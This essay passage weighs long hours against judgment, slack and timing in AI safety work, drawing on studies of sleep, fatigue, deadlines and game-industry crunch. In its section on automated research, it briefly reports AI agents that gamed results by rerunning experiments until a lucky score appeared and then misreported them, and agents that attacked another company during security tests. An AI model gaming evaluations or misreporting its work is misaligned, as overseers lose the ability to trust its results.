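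Salamon also questioned the hiring bar. She thought that no single project accounted for most of what mattered in AI safety, and that existing projects were short of managers. Someone hired just above the bar adds only what they contribute beyond the next candidate, or beyond what the project would gain if its managers had more time instead. Someone who isn't hired can still do useful work elsewhere. She added that much of the work was subtle and needed people with some slack, and she expected people averaging 35 hours a week to do more of it than people averaging 60.

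She did not object to people trying 60-hour weeks for a while, especially if the challenge appealed to them. She worried about people treating themselves as worthless after two years. She thought that talking about one another as units of labour would make people more afraid and less willing to say what they thought.

Another commenter thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to see whether you burn out. They suggested finding out instead by trying many jobs on many teams, noticing which parts of a job give you energy and which drain it, and watching for habits that might lead to burnout. They also suggested trying to get more done per hour.

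These alternatives matter because most of the loss in the table comes from people leaving the field permanently. A person who tries 60-hour weeks for six weeks, and stops if their sleep or mood gets worse, learns much of what they need to know and can usually go back to 40. But a short trial can't rule out burnout in the second year, and some employers may not let people return to shorter hours.

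### Work to do early and work to do late

Shlegeris and Salamon discussed labour as if it all lost value at the same rate. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some kinds of work are worth more if done early and others if done late.

Ord's reason for waiting is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He called this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that a different risk was more serious, that the approach was wrong, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

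If the value of safety work rises tenfold over 25 years, it grows by about 10% a year, which makes the discount rate negative. Burning out at the start would then do less harm than burning out near the end.

He gave four reasons to do some work early:

- **Setting direction.** If a field is preparing for the wrong problem, each year before it changes course wastes more work.
- **Self-improvement.** A skill or a better-run organisation is useful for longer if it comes sooner. Ord thought it especially valuable to lower the risk that an organisation or movement collapses.
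- **Growth.** People who join a movement can recruit others. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could well lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has to go through many stages in order, and adding people later can't make up for a late start.

He was least sure about the last of these, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He thought early work on direction or growth could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Early research on specific risks could still be worth doing if it showed which risks were credible, gave the field academic standing or helped attract people.

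When Ord wrote this, the median expert in a recent survey expected roughly human-level AI around 2040, which left 26 years for growth to compound. A movement that grows by 25% a year becomes about 330 times as large in 26 years, but only twice as large in three. Researchers can also see the problem much more easily now, because they can experiment on AI systems that already deceive people or cheat on tasks. Both changes favour more direct research and less recruitment if AGI is close.

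Ord does not assume that timelines are short. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), he gave a median of 2038 for the arrival of AI that was doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His 80% range ran from three years to a hundred. He had once thought there was no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he saw only a one in five chance of such AI arriving within five years, so the book kept 80% of its expected value.

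That calculation depends a lot on the forecast. If someone's median forecast is two years and the chance of arrival is constant, the book keeps only 18% of its value, because that is the chance that five years will pass without AGI. Ord also pointed out that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. He thought this sometimes mattered more than the chance of finishing too late. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time once they allowed for timelines.

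None of this was meant as permission to slack off. Ord described a race against AI that might be a sprint or a marathon. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. One of the mistakes the interview lists is treating "we don't know" as a reason to carry on as usual.

### Whether short timelines give more leverage

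Leverage is how much a given amount of work would change the outcome if a particular timeline is correct. A researcher who thinks AGI will probably take ten years might still plan for three if their work would make much more difference on the shorter timeline.

Forethought compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. People often argue that the earliest date offers the most leverage, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought accepted both points but noted that more time lets the field gather money and researchers and learn what helps. Governments and other institutions will also do more on their own if there is more time, which lowers the risk but leaves less for any one person to prevent.

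The note also considers what preventing a takeover would achieve, since humanity might avoid one and still end up with a few people holding nearly all the power, or with a catastrophic war. Two of the researchers estimated how good a future without a takeover would be. One put its value 29% higher for a transition in 2035 than for one in 2027, and the other put it 54% higher. They estimated that a fast transition in 2027 would make extreme concentration of power more likely, while one in 2045 would give authoritarian governments more influence.

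On those figures, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should favour the 2027 case only if they could lower the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in it. Forethought believed that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start at once might well manage this, but that funders probably couldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively recommended planning for 2045.

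Both researchers described many of the inputs to their estimates as guesses, and said that on another day they might have rated the 2027 future highest. The ratio also leaves out how likely each date is. For example, a hypothetical researcher gives 2027 a 40% chance and 2035 a 60% chance, and could lower the risk by 2 points if the date is 2027 and by 1 point if it is 2035. If the 2035 future is worth 1.4 times as much, planning for 2027 scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and planning for 2035 scores 0.6 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.84. A small change to any of these numbers could reverse the result.

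A contributor to an effective altruism forum drew up a similar list in 2026 and found it hard to say which side was stronger. One reason to plan for short timelines was that people can predict the near future better. Another was that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may think most of the danger comes from advanced AI arriving unusually early. A third was that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse.

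One reason to plan for longer timelines is that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Another is that some work, such as certain international agreements, may need many steps in sequence. The Trump administration may also be unusually unlikely to adopt safety regulation, so policy work could have better prospects after it leaves office. Finally, someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely might focus on the cases in which humanity has a real chance, and those probably have longer timelines.

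The contributor was most persuaded by the argument that work for long timelines can wait, while work for short timelines has to happen now. The argument is reasonable for a report that takes three months to write whenever someone starts it. It fails for the kinds of work that Ord wanted people to start early, because nobody can build a research field in the final year. A field can also work on short and long timelines at the same time. The contributor suggested that staff at the leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and secondary school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

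Leverage affects how hard to work as well as what to work on. The year-long sprint in the earlier model ends 3 units ahead if AGI arrives just as it finishes and 3 units behind if AGI takes much longer. If those are the only two possibilities, the sprint breaks even at a 50% chance of early arrival. If each unit of work does twice as much good in the early case, the break-even chance falls to one in three.

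Working longer hours now helps only if the project can produce results early. A doctoral student whose thesis will be ready in 2031 gains nothing in the 2027 case by working on it 60 hours a week. The same student would make more difference in that case by spending 40 hours a week helping a company write its safety policy this winter. It therefore makes sense to choose the project before deciding whether it needs a sprint.

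### What automated research does to human hours

Shlegeris expected labour to be plentiful later because more people would join the field, but AI agents could make some kinds of labour plentiful much sooner. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten known faults in small AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

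Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring. It then tried to improve on its own results and those of the other agents. A good method had to improve the model's scores on several safety tests without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen.

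The researchers also gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the people covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the computers used for training, while eight hours of one person's time would cost $1,200. The agents had an advantage in the contest because only they could test and revise their methods. Each winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score somewhat. Even so, with a price difference this large, human work on fixes for a well-measured fault is likely to lose value quickly, so a researcher has little reason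 to give up sleep to do it.

Chen and colleagues proposed that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. This makes building a good test more valuable, because agents can try 150 methods against it within days. Building tests also remains necessary, because agents have no score to improve when a fault is new or too rare to measure. Faults that appear only after an AI has worked for days are even harder to work on, because each experiment takes so long.

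Agents have done worse when they had to invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The models had never seen the paper on that method and could not search the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still fell short of the human method.

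Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the results misleadingly. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully. Chen and colleagues also found rule-breaking, but in only 2.4% of attempts, and most of it was the same practice of rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score.

Checking can use up much of the time that agents save. If a project takes a person 20 hours to design, 60 hours to carry out and 20 hours to check, having agents carry it out lets that person finish 2.5 times as many projects. If checking the agents' work takes 40 hours instead of 20, the person finishes only about 1.7 times as many. In either case, an hour of human work is worth more than before, as long as only people can do the designing and checking.

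Other evidence suggests that this is still largely true. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) draws its conclusion from two case studies, and notes that agents have made progress only on tests of narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. At that rate of improvement, a researcher can't count on any particular skill staying scarce for long.

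The value of a human hour could therefore rise for a while, as each person directs more AI agents, and then fall sharply once the agents no longer need directing. This gives researchers a reason to stay healthy for the period when their judgement counts most, but also not to put off important work for too long, because nobody knows when that period will end.

Automation also changes which work is left for people. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time. Restarting a failed job at 9 p.m. was one of the better reasons for a researcher to work late, and agents can increasingly do that. Much of the remaining work is deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. This is closer to hard thinking, which probably benefits much less from a longer week than operations work does.

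## Working hard when it is unclear what helps

Deciding what to test is difficult partly because nobody knows which lines of AI safety research will matter. Extra hours on the wrong one may achieve nothing or even do harm. Anna Salamon's first principle in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* was that the length of an emergency matters. Her second, which addresses this problem, is that it also matters how well people know what to do about the emergency.

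People with free time tend to read, learn new skills, make friends and improve their homes, and Salamon thought much of this makes them more capable in general. Someone who understands a problem accurately may do well to give up some of these activities to work on it. Her example is a person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage. They know that money will solve the problem, so it can make sense to work very long hours at a mind-numbing job. She advised people who lack such an understanding against this trade, even when the problem is important and time is short, because their general abilities are more likely to help than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them.

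An AI safety researcher can spend 60 hours a week on a method for detecting deception without knowing whether it will work on more capable models, whether any company will use it, or whether deception is the main danger. Salamon suspected that most people who were burning themselves out on one path might contribute at least as much by building general abilities, even over five years. These included engineering and scientific skill, practice at finishing projects in groups, and honesty under pressure. She based this view more on how poorly people understood what would help than on beliefs about timelines. She thought that AI being an emergency was no reason for people to exhaust themselves in more or less random machine-learning internships.

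Researchers understand AI safety better than they did when she wrote this in 2022, but they still can't tell whether the faults they can measure in AI systems are the ones that will matter most.

Some commenters on *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* doubted that free time builds much ability. Ben Pace thought people spend much of it on feeling good and gaining status among friends. Another commenter asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more about AI risk than an hour spent thinking about it. Salamon's argument is stronger for abilities close to the work. A researcher who cuts back from 60 hours a week to 50 and spends the other ten learning statistics will probably use what they learn, whatever project they work on next.

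### Choosing well or working longer

*Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers* (2022) compares how hours and project choice affect impact. If output is proportional to hours, someone who works 60% of the hours has 60% of the impact. But a project's value is the product of several factors, some of which can differ tenfold between projects, so getting one or two wrong can leave less than 10% of the possible impact. It is also hard to tell a project that lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.02% from one that lowers it by 0.002% or not at all.

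Readers objected that real differences between projects are much smaller, because every project has side effects that are hard to predict. Putz argued that hard work matters more than the essay implied, since the economy rewards speed. He thought the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, for example, would have made far less than a fifth of his fortune with a fifth of the effort. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed later that year and a jury convicted him of fraud, so he is now a better example of the harm bad judgment can do than of the value of speed. Putz also pointed out that good judgment takes time to acquire. Working longer hours can therefore improve people's choices if they spend some of the extra time investigating what to work on.

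### What slack is for

Slack is time and attention not committed to any task. In *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things*, Raemon described a winter when the Lightcone Infrastructure team took on many difficult projects at once. Raemon had thought of slack mainly as a reserve for emergencies and protection against exhaustion, but a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth suggested it could also be used for noticing subtle things and thinking about them.

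An overloaded person first stops noticing anything outside the task at hand. If they also neglect rest, they eventually become too tired to continue, but nothing that obvious happens when they miss an idea. Raemon thought this mattered most for problems that people don't yet know how to solve, such as AI alignment.

The argument comes from experience and is hard to test, because nobody can count the ideas they failed to have. But it is a reason to doubt the number of finished tasks as a measure of a sprint. A team that completes 20 planned experiments in a month will look productive even if its members would have realized in a quieter month that half the experiments were pointless.

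### Schmied's argument for trying less hard

Most arguments against overwork warn of burnout. Elias Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, offered one that applies even to people who never burn out:

1. People who try to improve the long-term future are very unsure whether they are doing good or harm.
2. They should therefore guard their judgment carefully, so that they don't do harm on average.
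3. Trying hard distorts judgment. It makes people more likely to reason their way to a conclusion they want, and leaves them less slack to question it.
4. Other things being equal, they should therefore try less hard.

He used "trying hard" to mean both working to the point of exhaustion and pursuing a goal with great intensity. Either can happen without the other, since someone can be fixated on a project while working 35 hours a week, or work 60 hours a week and remain willing to drop it.

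Schmied supported the first premise by listing ways that AI safety work could backfire. Bad regulation could make things worse, activists could turn people against their cause, and weak research could create a false sense of security. Technical work could also speed up AI progress. He noted that AI safety activity had contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He was sceptical of several of these worries but did not think people could ignore them. He also quoted Holden Karnofsky, who tends to think the odds that his actions do good are worse than 51 to 49 but is still excited to work on AI safety.

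The closer the odds that a project will help rather than harm are to even, the smaller the loss of judgment needed to cancel the benefit of longer hours. Suppose a unit of work does one unit of good on a helpful project and one unit of harm on a harmful one, and that a 60-hour week again produces 47.5 units of work and a 40-hour week 40.

| Chance of choosing a helpful project on a 40-hour week | Fall in that chance that cancels the gain from a 60-hour week |
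|---|---|
| 51% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 60% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 75% | 3.9 percentage points |
| 90% | 6.3 percentage points |

If a project has a 60% chance of helping and otherwise does equal harm, a 40-hour week has an expected value of 40 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 8. If working the longer week lowers the chance of helping to 58.4%, its expected value is also about 8. If the chance is only 51%, neither schedule achieves much, and the researcher should probably spend the time finding out whether the project helps.

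### Objections and replies

One reader thought that only the group's judgment matters. A community of biased people might reach sound conclusions, just as in a court the prosecution and the defence each argue for an assigned conclusion and the better argument is supposed to win.

Schmied replied that a company that misjudges its market can go out of business, but nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future. He also guessed that the most influential people are often those who work hardest, so their mistakes would spread. He accepted that good arguments sometimes win, but said that how often they do is an empirical question. The comparison with a court also depends on having a judge with no stake in the case and a lawyer on each side. An AI safety organisation could imitate this by asking someone outside a project to make the best case for stopping it.

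The same reader objected that doing less is not a neutral choice. If people are responsible for harm they fail to prevent, a researcher who eases off may do as much damage as one who picks a bad project. Schmied agreed that people shouldn't do nothing. He considered the distortion one reason to do less, but conceded that the arguments for trying harder might outweigh it.

Another reader pointed out that reflecting on whether a plan makes sense is a way of trying hard. On this view, people should push less hard in one fixed direction but need not work less overall. Schmied was unhappy with his framing, but he doubted that a determined person could protect their judgment just by resolving to be objective. He speculated that wanting something changes how people perceive the world at a level they can't consciously correct. He would admire someone who worked extremely hard and warned others not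 to rely on them for judgment.

### Whether hard work distorts judgment

The argument depends on the third premise, and Schmied gave little evidence for it. He wrote that people bend evidence to justify a goal they are pushing towards. In a footnote, he added that this was well known in psychology and that an AI model had written the sentence. Experiments on tired people test a related claim, that long hours impair judgment through lost sleep or mental fatigue.

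One of them, *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, tested a sleep schedule like that of a bad week at work. It randomly assigned 40 young adults to go to bed at either 10.30 p.m. or 1.30 a.m. from Monday to Friday, and to get up at 7.30 a.m. The late group slept about an hour and a half less each night. By Friday, their sustained attention was 0.68 standard deviations worse, so the average member did worse than about 75% of the early group. They were also 1.27 standard deviations sleepier.

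Choosing a research project takes more than the attention needed to avoid slips. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found that lost sleep harmed alertness and sustained attention more than it harmed working memory and the mental control needed for complex tasks. According to the review *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, logical reasoning also holds up fairly well. Sleep-deprived people have more trouble using the results of past choices to guide later ones. A tired researcher might therefore still follow a proof but be slow to act on evidence that an approach has failed.

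Lim, Bennett and Drummond (2025) tested this kind of learning in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*. Thirty-six healthy adults spent five hours a night in bed for one week and nine hours a night for another, in varying order. At the end of each week, they played a 150-round game, choosing between two islands. One island paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in each round there was a 10% chance that these odds would swap without warning. After the week of short nights, participants responded more strongly to rewards and chose more randomly, but they picked the better island as often as when they were rested.

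An earlier experiment, *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?* (Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues, 2020), limited 32 people to four hours of sleep a night for two nights. According to Lim and colleagues, the participants became less sensitive to negative feedback. The two results differ, but either change would give good news more weight relative to bad news, which would be a dangerous bias in a researcher who hopes an experiment will work. In other experiments by Lim's group, people short of sleep relied less on new evidence and more on the odds they started with.

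Other studies found no effect. In *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback*, two nights of short sleep did not make people gamble more or change how the wording of the options affected their choices. The paper warns that this young field probably publishes too few negative results. That caution also applies to *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review in which 16 of 25 articles linked lost sleep to worse decisions.

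Sleep also matters for Salamon's general abilities because it affects learning. *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* pooled earlier studies and found that losing sleep before learning something reduced memory of it by 0.62 standard deviations, while losing sleep afterwards reduced it by 0.28. Someone who gives up sleep to learn faster may therefore lose much of the benefit.

But people can work long hours without losing sleep. A 60-hour week and eight hours of sleep a night leave 52 hours for everything else. A 90-hour week leaves 22, or about three hours a day for meals, travel and family, so most people would probably sleep less. The sleep experiments are therefore more relevant to the extreme weeks that some AI company staff describe than to a 60-hour week.

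### Mental fatigue without sleep loss

Evidence on rested people who have made many decisions is more divided. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, examined 26,501 loan applications at a bank and found that credit officers approved fewer around midday than early or late in the day. They estimated that the bank would have collected about $509,000 more in one month if officers had approved loans at the early-morning rate. The pattern might reflect tiredness before a break, but the officers evidently did not get steadily worse through the day. Different kinds of applications may also have arrived at different times.

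Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rated how urgently callers needed care. Calls went more or less at random to whoever was on duty, so tired and fresh nurses handled similar cases. The researchers compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with colleagues who had just started the afternoon shift, and calls before breaks with calls after them. A journal approved their plan before they ran the main analysis, which made it harder to search the data for a pattern afterwards.

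The researchers expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual rating more often and to rate cases as more urgent. In all the main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This is strong evidence about trained nurses making familiar decisions within a shift, but weaker evidence about a researcher in the third month of a sprint who has to decide whether the whole project is a mistake.

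A laboratory experiment did find a change after a much shorter effort. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, gave one group 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work while another watched relaxing videos. The tired group became less consistent in its economic choices. Experienced nurses may be less vulnerable because they have a settled routine. If so, research strategy is more like the laboratory task, since few people have a routine for it.

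In Interconnects' *Burning out*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that working too hard forces people into narrower and less creative approaches. He said that as he gets closer to burnout, his writing gets worse and so does his ability to spot technical dead ends. This is one person's testimony, and he couldn't compare his decisions with those he would have made when rested. But unlike the people in these experiments, he does the kind of work in question.

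If longer hours make researchers slower to notice dead ends, the delay could cancel out the extra work. Suppose a researcher begins a 26-week project with a method that can't work. On 40-hour weeks, they notice after four weeks and switch to one that can, which leaves 22 useful weeks and 880 units of work. On 60-hour weeks, they would produce 1,045 units if they noticed just as quickly, but only about 880 if they noticed three and a half weeks later.

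### How urgency affects the choice of projects

Urgency can also lead people to choose projects because they are quick. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has described volunteers who get frustrated with protests because they start small and need a lot of cooperation. These volunteers would rather try to make a viral post or video, which one person can do in a few days. Elmore thinks such efforts achieve little on average. Her own strategy runs for another three to six years, with some benefits along the way, and she says people have told her this means she isn't taking the problem seriously.

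When a reader asked whether nobody should work on the shortest timelines, she replied by asking whether the people who claim to do so are really working or only panicking. Her organisation needs patient volunteers, so she has an interest in the matter, and she gave no figures for what protests or viral posts achieve. Quick projects can also be the right choice if a law is about to pass. But the mistake she describes is easy to make, because someone who posts something tonight can feel that they have responded to the emergency.

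Fear may affect forecasts too. In *Cutting AI safety down to size* (November 2024), Elmore wrote that her sense of the risk had risen to about 60%, partly because of real events but mainly because she had felt scared and powerless every day. Someone who used such an estimate to justify working harder would be treating their own fear as evidence.

Salamon suggested being wary of urgent messages in general, though any particular warning may be true. People pass on claims of an emergency partly because the claims are alarming, and con artists rush their victims because people make worse decisions in a hurry. She recommended treating a demand for immediate action a little like a request for money, and checking it again later when calmer.

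A 2026 LessWrong post warned of worse consequences than wasted effort. The writer had noticed more people saying "we are in the endgame" after a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal security tests. The writer expected the mood to spread with each new incident, and feared that some people would, in desperation, do enough harm to cancel out everything else. But the writer still thought desperate measures were needed and often led to better results.

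The post relied on personal observation and offered no way to tell a useful desperate measure from a harmful one. One sensible test is whether people can undo the action. A researcher can abandon a rushed experiment the next day, but a campaigner who breaks the law or threatens someone may discredit the field for years.

### Carrying on as usual

The same writer also saw people who didn't push themselves hard enough because they assumed life would continue as normal. People can use uncertainty as an excuse for this. Schmied admitted that he had sometimes felt tempted to avoid thinking about all the ways his work might do harm, because there were so many.

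Rob Bensinger, replying to Salamon, thought that many people needed nearly the opposite of her advice. He thought they asked too little of themselves and could achieve more if they used their time more deliberately and stopped assuming they would collapse if they worked harder. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do and too rarely try things that are hard or scare them. She suspected that these were often the same people who burned themselves out. This can happen when someone works long hours on safe, familiar tasks to avoid a harder one.

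She also thought an emergency could be a wake-up call. Some people who come close to death drop old habits and obligations and concentrate on what matters to them. For someone worried about AI, this might mean attempting research that could surprise them instead of work that feels predictable. She suggested looking at how people live to tell this response from a harmful sprint. People who have responded well tend to exercise, study and take an interest in new things, while those in a harmful sprint may live on stimulants and say they have no time to read a textbook.

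### Which work suits long hours

Salamon's caution applies least to well-specified work. She conceded to Shlegeris that 60 hours a week could beat 35 on a single, defined engineering project to which each person mattered only briefly. She thought the longer week might also feel saner, because people who limited themselves to 35 hours might do so by shutting out how much the project mattered. But she would still have kept holidays, days of rest and some slack, because without them she expected many people to work hard at pointless subtasks.

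The table extends her distinction to other kinds of work. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Type of work | How clear the goal is | When mistakes usually show | Case for long hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to an agreed specification | Very clear | Within hours or days | Strong |
| Running a planned set of experiments | Fairly clear | Within days or weeks | Moderate, if someone keeps checking the plan |
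| Choosing a research direction | Unclear | After months or years | Weak |
| Deciding which policy to campaign for | Disputed | After years, if at all | Weak |

One job can include several of these. An engineer might reasonably work long hours to finish a testing tool, but should first decide, while rested, whether anyone needs it. A campaigner might work 60 hours in the week of a protest and far fewer when choosing the next demand.

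## Deadlines and sprints of fixed length

A campaigner who works 60 hours in the week of a protest can stop when the protest is over. The protest is a real external deadline because the campaigner can't move the date, and work finished after it is worth much less. A vote in parliament or the release of a new AI model is the same kind of deadline for the people who have to prepare for it. Missing a conference deadline matters less, because a researcher can usually submit the paper to another machine-learning conference a few months later.

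Missing a self-imposed deadline, such as finishing a draft by Friday, often has no consequences, so the deadline raises effort only if the person takes it seriously. An open-ended sense of emergency has no date. It can make people work harder today, but finishing a task doesn't bring it closer to ending. In the 80,000 Hours interview about Spencer Greenberg's survey, Luisa Rodriguez read out a comment from someone who almost never felt they had done enough in a day, since there is always more that the world needs.

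### Self-imposed deadlines

The best-known experiments on self-imposed deadlines, published by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in 2002, can no longer count as evidence. In one, 99 professionals each wrote three short papers, either by evenly spaced dates or by dates they chose themselves. In the other, 60 people each proofread three documents within 21 days, earning 10 cents for every error they found and losing $1 for every day they were late. A third had a deadline every seven days, a third set their own deadlines, and a third had only the final date. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly found 136 errors on average, compared with 71 for those with only the final date.

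The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Two days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had shown in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that 18 of the 20 people with only a final deadline in the proofreading study matched another participant in the number of errors they found in each of the three documents. The supposed effect of weekly deadlines was 2.5 standard deviations, larger than the difference in height between men and women. The three concluded that someone had severely tampered with the data or made them up. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that neither his records nor his memory could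 explain them.

*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and doubled the payments. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so, spreading them over the three weeks. But the three groups hardly differed in errors found, days late or money earned. A nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier had given the same result. With about 40 people in each group, the 2025 experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.6 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one.

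Intermediate deadlines can even do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment in which other researchers paid people $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when only the total counted. When they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks, so that one bad week meant failing, about 40% did. In an earlier experiment of their own, Hyndman and Bisin found that people with strict deadlines did worse. They thought this was because people put off the work until the deadline was close and then found it harder than expected.

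Most of these participants did dull tasks for small payments, and the proofreading texts were computer-generated nonsense. AI safety researchers usually care more about their work, so they may need less help to start it. But they are at least as likely to misjudge how long it will take. It is therefore safer for them to use a self-imposed deadline as a date to review progress than to set a penalty for missing it.

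### Time pressure and creative thinking

The fullest record of how deadline pressure affects skilled project work is *Creativity Under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002), which followed 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven US companies in the chemical, high-tech and consumer products industries. Every working day until the project ended, each person was emailed a short questionnaire asking them to rate the day's time pressure from one to seven and describe one event that stood out. The researchers analysed 9,134 completed forms and checked each description for signs of creative thinking, such as having an idea or gaining an insight.

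People were 45% less likely to show creative thinking on days they rated seven for time pressure than on other days. Creative thinking appeared in about 5% of all entries, so this is a drop from roughly one day in 20 to one in 36. More pressure on one day was also followed by less creative thinking over the next two, and high pressure in a project's first week was associated with less creative thinking throughout the first half of the project.

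On high-pressure days, people worked longer, generally felt more energised and rated themselves as more creative, but their diaries showed they were less creative. A researcher in the middle of a sprint is therefore a poor judge of whether it is helping.

The study doesn't establish that pressure caused the fall. A project in trouble creates both pressure and many urgent repairs, and the repairs leave little time for new ideas. The diaries also covered only one event a day, so on a hectic day someone may have had a good idea but written about the crisis instead.

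Some people did think creatively under heavy pressure, usually on days when they spent much of their time on a single activity, worked with one colleague instead of a group, and understood why the work was urgent. Amabile and colleagues called this being "on a mission". More often, people under pressure were "on a treadmill", with constant interruptions, group meetings and last-minute changes of plan. They didn't work longer hours on treadmill days than on mission days, yet they felt more pressed for time. People in AI safety seldom need persuading that their work matters, so an employer can probably help them more by cancelling meetings than by explaining the stakes. In a Harvard Business School interview reposted in Technoccult's *deadline pressures are bad for creativity* (2012), Amabile doubted that most people could work for long even "on a mission" without burning out.

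On average, time pressure has almost no relationship with creative work. *The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes* (Yuan, Wu and Xie, 2024) pooled 44 samples with 14,694 people and found a correlation of 0.03 between time pressure and innovative performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. Results varied widely between studies, so the average may hide benefits in some workplaces and harm in others. *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity* (Yu and Wang, 2022) found signs of both in 342 pairs of employees and supervisors. Time pressure was linked to more burnout, which was linked to less creativity, but it also led some employees to reshape their own jobs, which was linked to more creativity.

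### Crunch in game development

Game developers call extended overtime "crunch", and studios most often resort to it before a release. GamesIndustry.biz's *Two thirds of devs still working crunch* reports that in an older survey by the International Game Developers Association, almost half of those who crunched worked 60-hour weeks, and 17% worked 70 hours or more.

Crunch seems to have become less common. In IGDA's *Developer Satisfaction Survey 2023* (2024), 28% of respondents said their job involved crunch, down from 41% in 2019. Another 25% worked overtime that they didn't call crunch, according to GamesMarkt's *Crunch or Long Hours Expected as a Normal Part of the Job*. The 777 respondents heard about the survey by word of mouth, so some of the fall may reflect who chose to answer. In a union survey from the same year, more than half of respondents had crunched in the previous two years,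 even though most averaged a standard 40-hour week, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Survey finds more than half of game developers experience crunch*. People whose average hours are normal can therefore still work very long hours for months.

The best data on whether crunch improves the product come from the Game Outcomes Project, in which Paul Tozour and colleagues surveyed developers about how their teams worked and how their games turned out. They concluded that "Crunch Makes Games Worse", the subtitle of *The Game Outcomes Project, Part 4* in Game Developer. Projects with a lot of crunch had lower review scores and a lower return on investment (Game Informer, 2016). Tozour's team found no convincing evidence that any amount of overtime helped. Voluntary overtime was associated with less harm than mandatory overtime, according to Game Developer.

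However, games made with crunch also tended to suffer from poor planning and miscommunication, which could make a game worse by themselves. The comparison can therefore make crunch look harmful even when it helps. Suppose that without crunch a well-planned game scores 80 and a badly planned one 65, that crunch adds 3 points to either, and that half of all games are well planned. If 20% of the well-planned games and 80% of the badly planned ones go through crunch, the games with crunch average 71 and the others 77, even though crunch raised the score of every game that went through it.

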